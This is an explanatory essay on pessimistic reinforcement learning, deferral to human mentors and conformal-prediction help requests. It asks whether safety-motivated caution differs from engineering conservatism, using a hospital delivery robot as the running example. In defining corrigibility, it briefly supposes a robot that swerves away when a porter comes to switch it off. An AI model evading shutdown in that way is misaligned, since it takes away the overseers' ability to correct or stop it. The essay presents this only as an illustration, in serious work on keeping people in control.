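# What safety-motivated pessimism adds beyond engineering conservatism

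## Two reasons for building a cautious agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical feedback which actions to take. Such programs often do badly in situations they have little data about, so engineers improve their performance by building in caution. The program rates an action lower when there is little evidence about it, or leaves the decision to a person. Some AI safety researchers have proposed very similar programs, but their aim is to prevent catastrophes that nobody has described in advance and to keep people in control. It is far from obvious whether that aim requires any new mathematics.

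Suppose a hospital robot carries medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. It always drives down the same corridor, which takes six minutes. The floor plan also shows a service passage behind the lifts that should take three, but the robot has never driven it.

A performance engineer would want the robot to hesitate because the three-minute estimate is a guess from a floor plan. Planning software that picks the fastest of dozens of guessed routes will tend to pick one whose time was underestimated, which slows deliveries. Penalizing routes the robot hasn't driven fixes much of that. The engineer would want this hesitation only until the travel time had been measured, for example by sending the robot down the passage twenty times on a quiet night.

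A safety researcher would also keep the robot in the corridor, but would object to the twenty test drives. A cable across the passage floor might power the ventilators on the ward above, or there might be a hazard that nobody in the building would have thought to list. In either case, the first drive would do the damage, and it might not show up in the delivery times.

### The parts of the problem

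The agent is whatever chooses the actions, here the robot's control software. After each action it receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, a number that the designers attach to outcomes (say, higher for a faster delivery). A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probability, in each situation. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual goal: a policy that maximises expected cumulative discounted reward, where "discounted" means that later rewards count for less. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, write the value of a policy $\pi$ as

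$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{k-t}r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big]$$

Here $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened so far, $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the result between 0 and 1. $\nu$ is a world-model, which is a hypothesis about what observations and rewards follow from any history of actions.

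Suppose the robot has two world-models. In the harmless one, the passage is a quicker way to the ward. In the harmful one, driving through it causes an accident and the hospital withdraws the robot for good. The agent starts with probabilities of 90% and 10% and updates them by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each model's probability by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales so that the total is one, which gives the posterior. After a thousand trips along the corridor, the posterior is still 90% and 10%, because both models predicted every trip equally well. The agent can get evidence that favours one model over the other only by driving through the passage.

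Suppose the corridor has a value of 0.6, and the passage has a value of 0.8 if harmless and 0 if harmful. An agent that averages over its uncertainty values the passage at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and takes it. An agent that scores each route by its worst plausible outcome values the passage at 0 and stays in the corridor. If an engineer instead subtracts 0.25 from the floor plan's 0.8 for lack of data, the passage's value is 0.55 and the robot also stays in the corridor. An agent can therefore take full account of its uncertainty without being cautious, and different calculations can lead to the same cautious choice.

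The robot may also have a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose an action when the robot asks. In the hospital, the mentor might be a porter watching a screen. Letting the mentor choose is called deferral.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. It is worst in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset and can't try actions out. If last year's logs cover little besides the corridor, a policy that prefers the passage takes the robot where the logs have little data. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes this as a mismatch between the recorded trajectories and those the best policy would produce. Learning makes the mismatch worse because, as Kumar and colleagues explain, training pushes the policy towards actions whose value the agent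 has overestimated. An ordinary agent corrects the error by trying the action and seeing what happens, but an offline agent can't. The safety researcher's robot is in a similar position by choice, because trying the action could itself cause harm.

Corrigibility is an agent's disposition to accept, and not undermine, correction or shutdown by its overseers. It is easily confused with deferral, but an agent can defer to people without being corrigible. For example, a robot might consult a porter because the porter knows faster routes, but still swerve away when the porter comes to switch it off.

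### What engineers mean by conservative

Engineering conservatism here means caution adopted so that a system meets its ordinary performance target despite error, noise or limited data. Structural engineers commonly add a safety margin, which is strength beyond what the expected load requires, or design for the worst case by making the structure carry the heaviest load in a stated range. Either way, they have to name the quantity that might turn out badly, such as weight or wind, before adding strength against it.

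*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), one of the earliest long texts on AI alignment, uses a toll bridge to illustrate conservative assumptions. A conservative revenue forecast assumes half the expected traffic, while a conservative structural design assumes ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. The two traffic figures differ by a factor of twenty because the worse mistake for the forecaster is to guess high, and for the builder it is to guess low.

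The passage also appears in a later forum post, *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML*, which uses it to separate conservative predictions from conservative decisions. One commenter defines "conservative" to cover both, as taking the worst case duly into account. Another objects that planning for an AI that invents nanotechnology is like worrying that a bridge will make its traffic a million times faster. The objection has some force, since a safety margin needs a limit that someone has to justify. The post's writer replies that many researchers themselves give extreme outcomes roughly a one-in-ten chance, and that bridge builders plan for far smaller risks.

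Just after the bridge example, Yudkowsky argues that designers should plan for the more powerful AI, and gives the stakes as a further reason "in addition to engineering conservatism". A traffic-control AI puts a few million lives at risk and a far more powerful one puts billions at risk, so by simple arithmetic a 0.1% chance of the second matters as much as certainty of the first. The two reasons for caution were therefore already separate in 2001. However, Yudkowsky was writing about what designers should assume, and offered no rule for how an agent should choose its actions. He also warns that engineers can make their assumptions so conservative that the problem becomes impossible, and this warning applies to every later proposal.

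### Where the methods came from

The rules came from earlier work elsewhere. In 1994 Matthias Heger published a worst-case form of Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the future reward for each action in each situation. Heger's version maximised the worst-case return instead of the average. According to Cohen and Hutter, Jiang and colleagues extended the approach to unknown environments in 1998, and Gaskett found in experiments in 2003 that pessimism this extreme did more harm than good. This is unsurprising, because a robot that judges every route by its worst conceivable outcome has no reason to leave the charging dock.

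Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) limited the worst case they considered. They used Markov decision processes, which model the world as a set of states where the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state. They allowed these probabilities to be wrong by up to some tolerance, and found policies that do as well as possible under the worst probabilities in that range. Researchers call a Markov decision process with this tolerance a robust Markov decision process.

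In May 2020, two groups, Kidambi and colleagues and Yu and colleagues, published offline methods that plan inside a deliberately pessimistic model of the world. In June, Kumar and colleagues published conservative Q-learning, and Cohen and Hutter described a pessimistic agent that maximises its worst-case reward over its most probable world-models. In September, *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) gave a general theory of why pessimism helps offline learners. In December, Jin and colleagues proved that, in one class of problems, pessimism is close to the best that any method can do.

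The citations give little evidence of borrowing among these similar ideas, though they all appeared within eight months. Cohen and Hutter discuss the work of 1994 and 2005 but cite none of the offline papers. They credit their agent to an optimistic agent that Sunehag and Hutter described in 2015, which assumes the best case to encourage exploration. They replaced its maximum over world-models with a minimum. Jin and colleagues cite neither Cohen and Hutter nor the 1994 and 2005 papers, and they too describe their penalty as an exploration bonus with its sign flipped. Buckman and colleagues draw the same analogy with optimism. They cite Cohen and Hutter, but under apprenticeship learning, as work on when to imitate a mentor, and they explicitly do not claim that the idea of pessimism itself is new.

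Several groups probably inverted a well-known idea independently at about the same time. The citations cannot rule out influence through talks, drafts or reviewers, and they don't show whether a reference shaped the work or was added in revision. Cohen and Hutter's reference list does not include Yudkowsky, so there is no documented link between the toll bridge and the pessimistic agent.

### Renaming, or a different question

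One position is that the safety researchers have renamed known methods. This is largely a reconstruction from the work of Buckman and colleagues, who don't argue for it themselves. They show that one family of their offline algorithms is exactly equivalent to building a robust Markov decision process from the data and solving it against an adversary. Cohen and Hutter's agent also picks the policy with the best worst case, and the visible difference is the set of possibilities over which the worst case ranges. Safety was also a goal before 2020, when the subfield of safe reinforcement learning already looked for guarantees against bad behaviour, often through pessimism.

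The opposing position is that the safety work addresses problems the older methods do not. Cohen and Hutter argue that robust methods need approximately correct odds for every state, which can be learned only by first observing each failure the policy is supposed to avoid. To learn the odds that a trip through the passage cuts the ventilators' power, somebody must have driven through it. Cohen and Hutter add that states rarely repeat in a complex environment, so a table of odds for each state is of little use to an advanced agent. On the engineering side, Buckman and colleagues also acknowledge a difference in aim. They use pessimism to improve expected performance, and they distinguish this from work on safety guarantees.

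Cohen and Hutter directed their argument at the methods of 2005, and it does not fully apply to those of 2020. The theorems of Buckman and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues require only reasonable data on some good policy, and a penalty on undriven routes keeps the robot out of the passage without requiring a crash there first. If the safety work adds something, it must be more than avoidance of the unfamiliar. A difference of aim does not settle the matter either, since two researchers can use the same method for different reasons. Four questions are more useful for identifying what the safety work adds.

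1. What does the caution protect? If the ventilators count only in so far as an accident lowers the delivery score, the caution is engineering conservatism, whatever its designers call it. The safety position needs cases where caution that serves the score and caution that prevents the accident lead to different choices.

2. What is guaranteed? Engineers usually bound regret, the reward lost over time against a reference such as the mentor or the best policy. A safety guarantee might instead bound the probability that the agent ever causes an unprecedented event, one that has not yet happened in its lifetime. Regret can stay small across ten thousand deliveries while one of them cuts the power to a ward.

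3. What is deferral for? The robot may ask the porter because the answer improves its deliveries, or because the decision belongs to the porter. The two come apart once the agent is confident that it knows better, since only the second reason still gives it cause to ask.

4. Do the assumptions hold for real systems? Many of the theorems need realisability, the assumption that the truth is among the hypotheses the agent considers. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when its set of world-models is very simple. A guarantee for a machine that nobody can build may still be a useful guide to design, but the hospital would need evidence that an approximation keeps enough of it.

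## Offline learning: marking down actions the data barely cover

The engineering case for pessimism is strongest in offline reinforcement learning. An uncertainty penalty keeps the hospital robot out of the passage that its driving data don't cover, which is also what a safety researcher would want. If the safety motive needs new mathematics, that mathematics must go beyond these methods.

### Why thin data look good

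Suppose a robot's logs cover two actions, A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1. The robot took A 1,000 times, with a mean reward of 0.70, and B twice, with a mean of 0.90. An agent that picks the action with the higher average chooses B, although an action with a true mean of 0.40 could average 0.90 over two lucky draws.

Subtracting an uncertainty penalty of $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tries, gives A a score of 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.67 and B a score of 0.90 − 0.71 = 0.19, so A now ranks above B. B may still be the better action. If its mean stayed at 0.90, it would overtake A on its nineteenth try, but an offline agent can't make the seventeen more tries this would take.

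The penalty reflects how little data there is on an action, and the designer chooses how large to make it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from the true mean, the average of $n$ independent rewards between 0 and 1 is off by more than $1/\sqrt{n}$ at most 27% of the time. Raising the penalty from $1/\sqrt{n}$ to 1.4 times that lowers the bound to 4%.

Picking the larger average introduces a bias, even though neither average is biased on its own, because it favours whichever estimate happened to err upwards. Buckman and colleagues give an extreme case with 1,000 actions whose rewards are always 0 (failure) or 1 (success). The first action succeeds 99% of the time and has 10,000 tries in the data. Each of the others succeeds 1% of the time and has one try. About ten of those 999 will have succeeded on their only try, so their average is a perfect 1, which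 the first action's almost certainly isn't. An agent that picks the highest average will therefore almost always choose a nearly worthless action. With the $1/\sqrt{n}$ penalty, the first action scores about 0.98 and the lucky ones score 0.

Tasks with many steps make this worse. The estimated value of an action includes the estimated value of the best action that follows, so an error late in the task feeds into every earlier estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this following action may never occur in the data, in which case its value is left over from the program's random initialisation. The survey also describes a 2019 experiment in which standard algorithms, trained on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre policy that had collected it.

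### Pessimistic value iteration

Jin and colleagues built the subtraction into a complete algorithm for tasks of $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. The algorithm works backwards from the last step. At each step $h$, it does the following for every state $x$ and action $a$.

1. It estimates from the data the immediate reward plus the value of the state that comes next, using the values it has already computed for step $h+1$.
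2. It subtracts a penalty $\Gamma_h(x,a)$.
3. It clips the result to lie between 0 and $H-h+1$, the most that the remaining steps can pay.
4. It picks the action with the highest score in each state, and uses that score as the state's value when it moves back to step $h-1$.

The theory requires only that, with high probability, the penalty $\Gamma_h(x,a)$ be at least as large as the error of the estimate for all states, actions and steps at once. Where there are no data, the penalty can equal the whole range of possible values, which is finite because the rewards are bounded.

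To see what this achieves, let $\iota_h(x,a)$ be the amount by which the score understates the action, taking the next step's values as given. It is negative when the score is too high. Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy, $\hat\pi$ for the learned one and $\hat Q_h$ for the scores. The lost reward then splits exactly into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}=\underbrace{-\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\iota_h]}_{\text{spurious correlation}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\iota_h]}_{\text{intrinsic uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\sum_{h}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\langle\hat Q_h,\,\pi^*_h-\hat\pi_h\rangle\big]}_{\text{optimisation error}}$$

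Spurious correlation is overestimation along the learned policy's path. It gets its name because the policy and the errors both come from the same data. Intrinsic uncertainty is underestimation along the best policy's path. Optimisation error is the score of the best policy's actions minus the score of the learned policy's actions, so it can't be positive if the agent always takes the top-scoring action.

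In the two-action example, if the true means are 0.70 for A and 0.40 for B, the agent that relies on the averages picks B and loses 0.30. Spurious correlation contributes 0.50 because B's score is 0.50 too high, and intrinsic uncertainty contributes nothing because A's score is correct. The optimisation error is 0.70 − 0.90 = −0.20, so the three terms add up to the loss of 0.30.

A valid penalty makes every score an underestimate, by at most twice the penalty. Spurious correlation can then no longer add to the loss, and what remains is

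$$V^{\pi^*}-V^{\hat\pi}\;\le\;2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Gamma_1(x_1,a_1)+\dots+\Gamma_H(x_H,a_H)\big]$$

Here $x_h$ is the state that the best policy reaches at step $h$ and $a_h$ is the action it takes there, so the right-hand side adds up penalties only along that policy's path. If A is the best action, the bound is 2 × 0.03, or about 0.06, however little anyone knows about B. If B really is worth 0.90, the agent gives up 0.20 by staying with A, and the bound is 1.41, which is useless when no reward exceeds 1. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise acknowledges that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

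Jin and colleagues proved that pessimism is close to optimal for linear problems, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of $d$ known features. For any algorithm, there is some linear problem and dataset on which the expected loss is at least a constant times the uncertainty along the best policy's path. The loss of pessimistic value iteration is never more than that uncertainty times a factor that grows with $d$ and $H$. Minimax optimality here means that, up to this factor, no method has a better worst case. The result doesn't show that pessimism does better on ordinary problems, and several later experiments found problems where it does worse.

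### Why naive methods need data about everything

Buckman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing overestimates with underestimates. Underestimating a policy does little harm as long as the agent rates one good policy about right. A single large overestimate can ruin the choice, because the agent will select exactly that policy. Write $u(\pi)$ for the uncertainty about a policy's value and $\alpha$ for the amount of pessimism, from 0 for a naive method to 1 for full pessimism. With high probability,

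$$\text{lost reward}\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\big[\text{shortfall}(\pi)+(1+\alpha)\,u(\pi)\big]+(1-\alpha)\max_{\pi}u(\pi)$$

where the shortfall is how much worse $\pi$ is than the best policy. The minimum needs one good policy that the data cover well, and a few expert demonstrations can supply that. The maximum runs over every policy there is, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. In the 1,000-action example, with $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the uncertainty, the naive bound is 0.01 + 1 and the fully pessimistic bound is 0.02.

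Theorists call the weaker requirement single-policy coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes the gain as being able to compete with any policy that the data cover well.

Buckman and colleagues argue that this worst-case bound probably isn't far too pessimistic about real tasks, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and most policies are poorly covered by the data, so an overrated policy will usually be a bad one. They tested the idea on an 8-by-8 grid where one move in five goes in a random direction. They compared a naive method with imitation of the logged policy and with two kinds of pessimism. Uncertainty-aware pessimism subtracts a penalty based on how much data there is, and proximal pessimism penalises any departure from the logged policy.

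Over 1,000 trials, the naive method did badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic policy, because many states had no data. It improved when the policy was more random. The uncertainty-aware method did best overall. The proximal method behaved like an improved form of imitation. Even unlimited data would not make it optimal, because its penalty never shrinks.

On four MinAtar games, which are simplified Atari games, the proximal method was the only pessimistic method available, since nobody had a sound way to compute uncertainty for neural networks. It imitated good data and improved somewhat on random data. In Freeway, though, it barely beat imitation, while the naive method came close to optimal on some datasets. The MinAtar results average only three trials each, so they support the theory less firmly than the grid results do.

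### Pessimism with neural networks

Kumar and colleagues' conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training objective of the network that estimates action values. The term lowers the estimates for actions the current policy is likely to choose and raises them for actions in the data, so that the policy's estimated value is below its true value. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that, ignoring approximation error, this gap grows with the distance between the learned policy and the one that generated the data, and vanishes when the two match. This is why Buckman and colleagues class the method as proximal.

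MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, and MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, train several models of the environment on the same data and use them to measure uncertainty. In MOPO, each model also predicts how widely the outcome could vary, and the method subtracts from the simulated reward a penalty based on the largest of these spreads. MOReL measures how far the models' predictions differ and ends the simulation with a low reward where they differ too much. Buckman and colleagues place both methods in their uncertainty-aware family but add that using an ensemble to measure uncertainty has little theoretical justification.

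The theorems require a penalty at least as large as the true error everywhere. There is a formula for such a penalty in linear problems, but not for neural networks. Several networks trained on the same data can agree on a wrong answer, so their disagreement is an unreliable measure of error. *Spurious Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2021) attributes earlier practical failures of pessimism to poor uncertainty estimates. Its method keeps the policy close to the logged behaviour early in training, while the estimates are still bad, then relaxes that constraint.

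Buckman and colleagues expected better uncertainty estimates to make proximal methods such as conservative Q-learning obsolete. On twelve simulated walking and running datasets, MOPO, an uncertainty-based method, averages 70.3, compared with 61.6 for conservative Q-learning, and newer methods exceed 80. But researchers were still using conservative Q-learning as a test case in 2026.

### How much pessimism helps

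Those averages come from Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, who question whether offline learning needs penalties. Their agent averages over an ensemble of 100 models instead of guarding against the bad ones, and keeps a memory so it can adapt once in use.

The first test of the approach was a choice between two actions. The data covered only one, which had a mean reward of 0.5. An agent with a large enough penalty stayed with that action for all 100 rounds, however good or bad the other was. The averaging agent tried the unknown action a few times and then settled on the better of the two. It did slightly worse than the penalised agent when the unknown action was bad, and much better when that action was good.

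On realistic tasks, the agent needed another way to stop overestimation. Ni and colleagues ran simulations for hundreds of steps, so that the estimates relied more on simulated rewards and less on the network's prediction of later rewards. They stopped a simulation once the models' predictions differed more than they did anywhere in the data. The design therefore still includes caution about unfamiliar territory, even though it no longer uses the penalty.

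The agent was competitive but rarely the clear winner. It averaged 80.1 on the walking and running tasks, against 83.6 for the best pessimistic method, and scored 28.8 against 64.9 on a set of maze tasks. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets with low quality, 5 of 7 with decent quality and moderate coverage, and only 3 of 15 with decent quality and narrow coverage. Logs that mostly record one corridor are most like this last group.

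Ni and colleagues also put penalties of various sizes back into their own agent, with these average scores:

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running (D4RL, 12 datasets) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running (NeoRL, 9 datasets) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Robotic hand (3 datasets) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
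| Mazes (4 datasets) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

The effect of penalties varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On one dataset for a hopping robot, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Heavy penalties hurt performance on 6 of 8 low-quality datasets, and *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* likewise found that conservative Q-learning got worse as the share of random data rose. The table is limited as practical advice because Ni and colleagues chose their agent's settings by testing it in the real environment. This is common in the field, but an engineer with only a fixed dataset couldn't do it and would have to choose the size of the penalty with much less information.

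Whether the reductions respect the symmetry of the task may matter more than how large they are. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, trained a network to move a two-jointed arm from four starting positions around a circle, then tested it from other positions. They lowered the values that the network learned from. When they lowered them in the same way at all four positions, making the reduction a hundred times larger did no harm, with test scores of 0.92 at a reduction of 0.1 and 0.99 at a reduction of 10. When the reductions broke the symmetry, scores fell from 0.73 to 0.23 over the same range.

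The harmful kind arises easily with real logs, because the penalty depends on where data happen to exist. Training the policy to give matching outputs for rotated versions of the same situation largely fixed this. However, the evidence comes from one small task, and the designers have to know the symmetry beforehand.

In all these experiments, pessimism counts as harmful when it lowers the average score. By that measure, the agent that tries the unknown action and adapts is an improvement. But it learns what the action does by taking it, so a safety researcher who objected to twenty test drives would object to this agent for the same reason. Since a performance engineer will drop the penalty wherever doing so raises the average score, the safety researcher needs another reason to keep it.

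### Must the agent see the failures first?

Cohen and Hutter's complaint about robust Markov decision processes turns on how these score an action, which is by the worst transition probabilities within a tolerance:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,a)}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ contains every distribution over next states that is within a set tolerance of the estimated one. Suppose we estimate that 1% of trips through the passage end in an accident, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The worst case is then 6%. If a safe trip is worth 0.8 and an accident 0, the passage scores 0.94 × 0.8 ≈ 0.75, which is more than the corridor's 0.6, so the robot takes the passage.

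The guarantee holds only if the true probabilities lie within the tolerance for every state and action. If the 1% is a guess from a floor plan and the true figure is 30%, the calculation offers no protection. A single unchecked entry can invalidate the guarantee, because the robot may choose the very route whose risk is underestimated. Cohen and Hutter therefore say that the method requires "observing every 'failure' state". By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the accident rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence could take about 740 drives. At a true rate of 30%, about 220 of them would end in accidents.

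The complaint holds for a tolerance fixed in advance, but the offline methods let the tolerance depend on the data. For a route with no drives, $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ then contains every possible distribution, including one in which an accident is certain. The passage therefore scores 0, and the robot stays in the corridor without anybody having crashed. Buckman and colleagues mean this kind of tolerance when they equate their uncertainty-aware methods with robust decision processes. So the need to visit failures doesn't distinguish safety work from the offline methods of 2020.

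The complaint is still partly right, because a tolerance based on counts assumes that states recur, and they rarely do in a complex environment. A neural network has to estimate whether a new situation resembles an old one, and the theorems don't guarantee that its estimate is correct.

### What the penalty protects

A penalty for sparse data can also miss rare accidents on routes that the robot has driven often. Suppose the logs hold 1,000 trips through the passage, the mean reward is 0.80, and one trip in 2,000 snags the ventilator cable. The logs have about a 61% chance of containing no accident. The penalty is 0.03, so the passage scores 0.77 and the robot uses it. Over the next 10,000 deliveries, it will snag the cable about five times.

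The theorem still holds. If a snag loses only the reward for that delivery, it lowers the average by 0.0004, and the passage has the higher expected reward. The penalty covers uncertainty about the average, and even a well-measured average can include a rare disaster. The designers could give the accident a huge negative reward, but they would have to anticipate it. Widening the range of rewards a thousandfold would also make a Hoeffding penalty a thousand times larger, for both the familiar corridor and the passage.

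Cohen and Hutter assume bounded rewards too, but they don't make the Markov assumption. Jin and colleagues do, requiring that each reward and next state depend on the past only through the current state and action. If the robot's state records only its position and battery level, but the danger depends on whether an electrician left a cable out on Tuesday, the data violate this assumption. Cohen and Hutter's agent takes the worst case over whole world-models, which may depend on everything that has happened so far.

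The offline agent also cannot ask anyone for help. Suppose the usual corridor is blocked and the robot has never tried any of the other routes. The penalties lower every route's score to the minimum of 0, so all the options tie. The algorithm still picks one, because a policy has to specify an action in every state. Cohen and Hutter's agent lets its mentor choose when it is in the same position, with a pessimistic value of 0.

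## Asking for help to keep task success high

Unlike the offline robot, a robot that can contact a person can ask for help when no route looks good. Roboticists have studied such requests for years, mainly because a well-timed answer helps a robot finish its task. Some of their methods have statistical guarantees, which makes them a good test of whether deferral needs a safety motive.

### How KnowNo decides when to ask

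*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduces KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a large language model. In the paper's main example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. Language models are often confident when they are wrong, so the robot might choose the metal bowl and start a fire.

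KnowNo treats each decision as a multiple-choice question.

1. The language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four candidate actions. The program adds a fifth option for anything not listed.
2. The model answers the question, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score.
3. The program keeps the options whose scores reach a cut-off.
4. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose, and the person stops the robot if none of the remaining options is right.

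Suppose a nurse sends the hospital robot for "the gloves". If we ignore the fifth option, the scores are 0.62 for the large gloves, 0.30 for the small ones, 0.05 for the oven gloves in the staff kitchen and 0.03 for a box of masks. With a cut-off of 0.25, only the large and small gloves remain, so the robot asks which size the nurse wants. If the large gloves had scored 0.90, no other option could have reached 0.25, and the robot would have fetched them without asking.

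The cut-off comes from a calibration set, a collection of tasks for which people have marked the correct option. For each task $i$, let $\kappa_i$ be 1 minus the score of the correct option. With $N$ tasks and a target success rate of $1-\epsilon$, the cut-off is $1-\hat q$, where $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest of the $\kappa_i$ and

$$k=\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon)\rceil$$

Ren and colleagues used 400 tasks. For a target of 85%, $k$ is 341, which makes the cut-off the 60th-lowest score among the correct options. A cut-off of 0.25 would mean the correct option scored at least 0.25 in 341 of the 400 tasks. A target of 95% would use the 20th-lowest score instead. If that score were 0.04, the oven gloves would remain an option too.

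### What conformal prediction guarantees

Statisticians call this way of choosing a cut-off conformal prediction. It guarantees that the set of surviving options, $C(x)$, contains the correct option $y$ with at least the target probability:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(y\in C(x)\big)\ge 1-\epsilon$$

If the new task comes from the same source as the calibration tasks, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places when we rank all the tasks by $\kappa$. So it lands in the first 341 places with probability 341/401, just over 85%.

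The scores don't have to be accurate for this to work. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5, which favoured the letters D and E whatever the question, the robot's plans still met the 85% target. The worse scores raised the help rate from 67% to 86%.

The 85% is an average over new tasks and over possible calibration sets. With 400 examples per set, one calibration set in a hundred would leave the true rate at about 81% or lower. Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating to a stricter level, roughly 89% here, so that they can be 99% confident the true rate is at least 85%. For tasks with several steps, they score the whole task by the lowest score the correct option gets at any step, so the guarantee covers the entire task.

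An 85% target permits about 150 failures in 1,000 tasks, regardless of which tasks fail or how serious the failures are. A fire counts the same as a wrong glove size. If 100 of the tasks involve moving oxygen cylinders, the robot could fail at all of them and still meet the target.

Some failures are harmless because the person sees that no option is right and stops the robot. The dangerous ones happen when the model is confident in a wrong option and only that option passes the cut-off. For example, if the metal bowl is the wrong choice but scores 0.90 and the plastic one scores 0.06, the robot goes ahead without asking, and nobody gets a chance to catch the mistake.

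Raising the target helps only up to a point. With $N$ calibration tasks, the highest target at which the robot can rule out any option is $N/(N+1)$, or 99.75% for 400 tasks. Limiting failures to one in 2,000 would take at least 1,999 labelled tasks, which is feasible, since labelling 400 multi-step tasks took about four hours. But the labels only reflect dangers that the labeller knows about. If nobody knows that a ventilator cable crosses the service passage, the labeller will mark the passage as the correct route, and conformal prediction will usually keep it among the remaining options.

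High success targets also mean more requests for help. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) point out in *CoFineLLM* that the help rate can become prohibitively high because the language model was not trained with prediction sets in mind. They fine-tune it with a penalty that applies when the correct option and another option both pass the cut-off. This lowered the help rate in their experiments, and recalibrating afterwards restores the guarantee.

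The guarantee no longer holds if the robot's tasks stop resembling the calibration tasks, for instance when the robot moves to a new wing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the guarantee assumes the order of the data carries no information, which is less plausible when decisions are made in sequence. Ren and colleagues also assume that the text describes the scene correctly, that the robot can carry out whatever it plans, and that the person answers truthfully.

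### How often the robot had to ask

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of score, highest first, until their total score passes a set level. They tuned the simpler rule to plan as well as KnowNo, so the comparison measures how much help each one needs.

| Task and target | Rule | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of tasks |
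| | Simpler rule | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, 100% of tasks |
| | Never ask | 41% | 38% | never |
| Kitchen errands, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| | Simpler rule | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| | Never ask | 62% | 51% | never |

Asking nearly doubled the success rate on the sorting task, but a person had to help in 46 of the 50 trials. Ren and colleagues had deliberately made many instructions ambiguous, so ordinary work might need less help. In the kitchen, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the robot finished only 76% of its tasks because the arm sometimes failed to carry out the plan.

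### Taking over from a robot in training

Robots that learn by imitation also need help, but for a different reason. They train a policy to copy an expert's actions, and small copying errors take them into situations that the expert never demonstrated, where they make bigger errors. In the DAgger algorithm (short for "dataset aggregation"), the expert gives the right action for each situation the robot reaches, and the policy is retrained with these answers added to the training data.

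Answering for every situation is a lot of work for the expert, so later versions ask less often. *BlenDAgger* (2026) divides these versions into human-gated methods, where a person watches and takes over when necessary, and robot-gated methods, where the robot asks for help. The triggers below come mostly from the overview in *TimelyDAgger* (2026), and *Reward-DAgger* (2026) adds one based on progress.

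| Method | What brings in the expert |
|---|---|
| DAgger | Every situation the learner reaches |
| HG-DAgger | The person watching decides to take over |
| SafeDAgger | A trained safety classifier raises a flag |
| EnsembleDAgger | Several versions of the policy disagree about the action |
| Diff-DAgger | The policy's training loss is high for the action it proposes |
| Reward-DAgger | A model that scores progress on the task signals trouble |

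HG-DAgger relies on the person's judgment, so each robot needs someone watching it. EnsembleDAgger removes the need for constant watching, but as in offline learning, its networks can all predict the same wrong action. All the methods in this family use the expert's corrections as training data so that the robot will need less help later.

### Later systems

In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) combined the two lines of work. They object that KnowNo assumes the robot can execute any plan it chooses. Their robot samples ten possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and has a language model describe the outcomes. These descriptions become the options of a multiple-choice question, along with "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls.

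When the task was to put a cup in a bin, people intervened in about 6% of steps, compared with 10% for HG-DAgger and 16% for EnsembleDAgger. A spoken question counted as one step.

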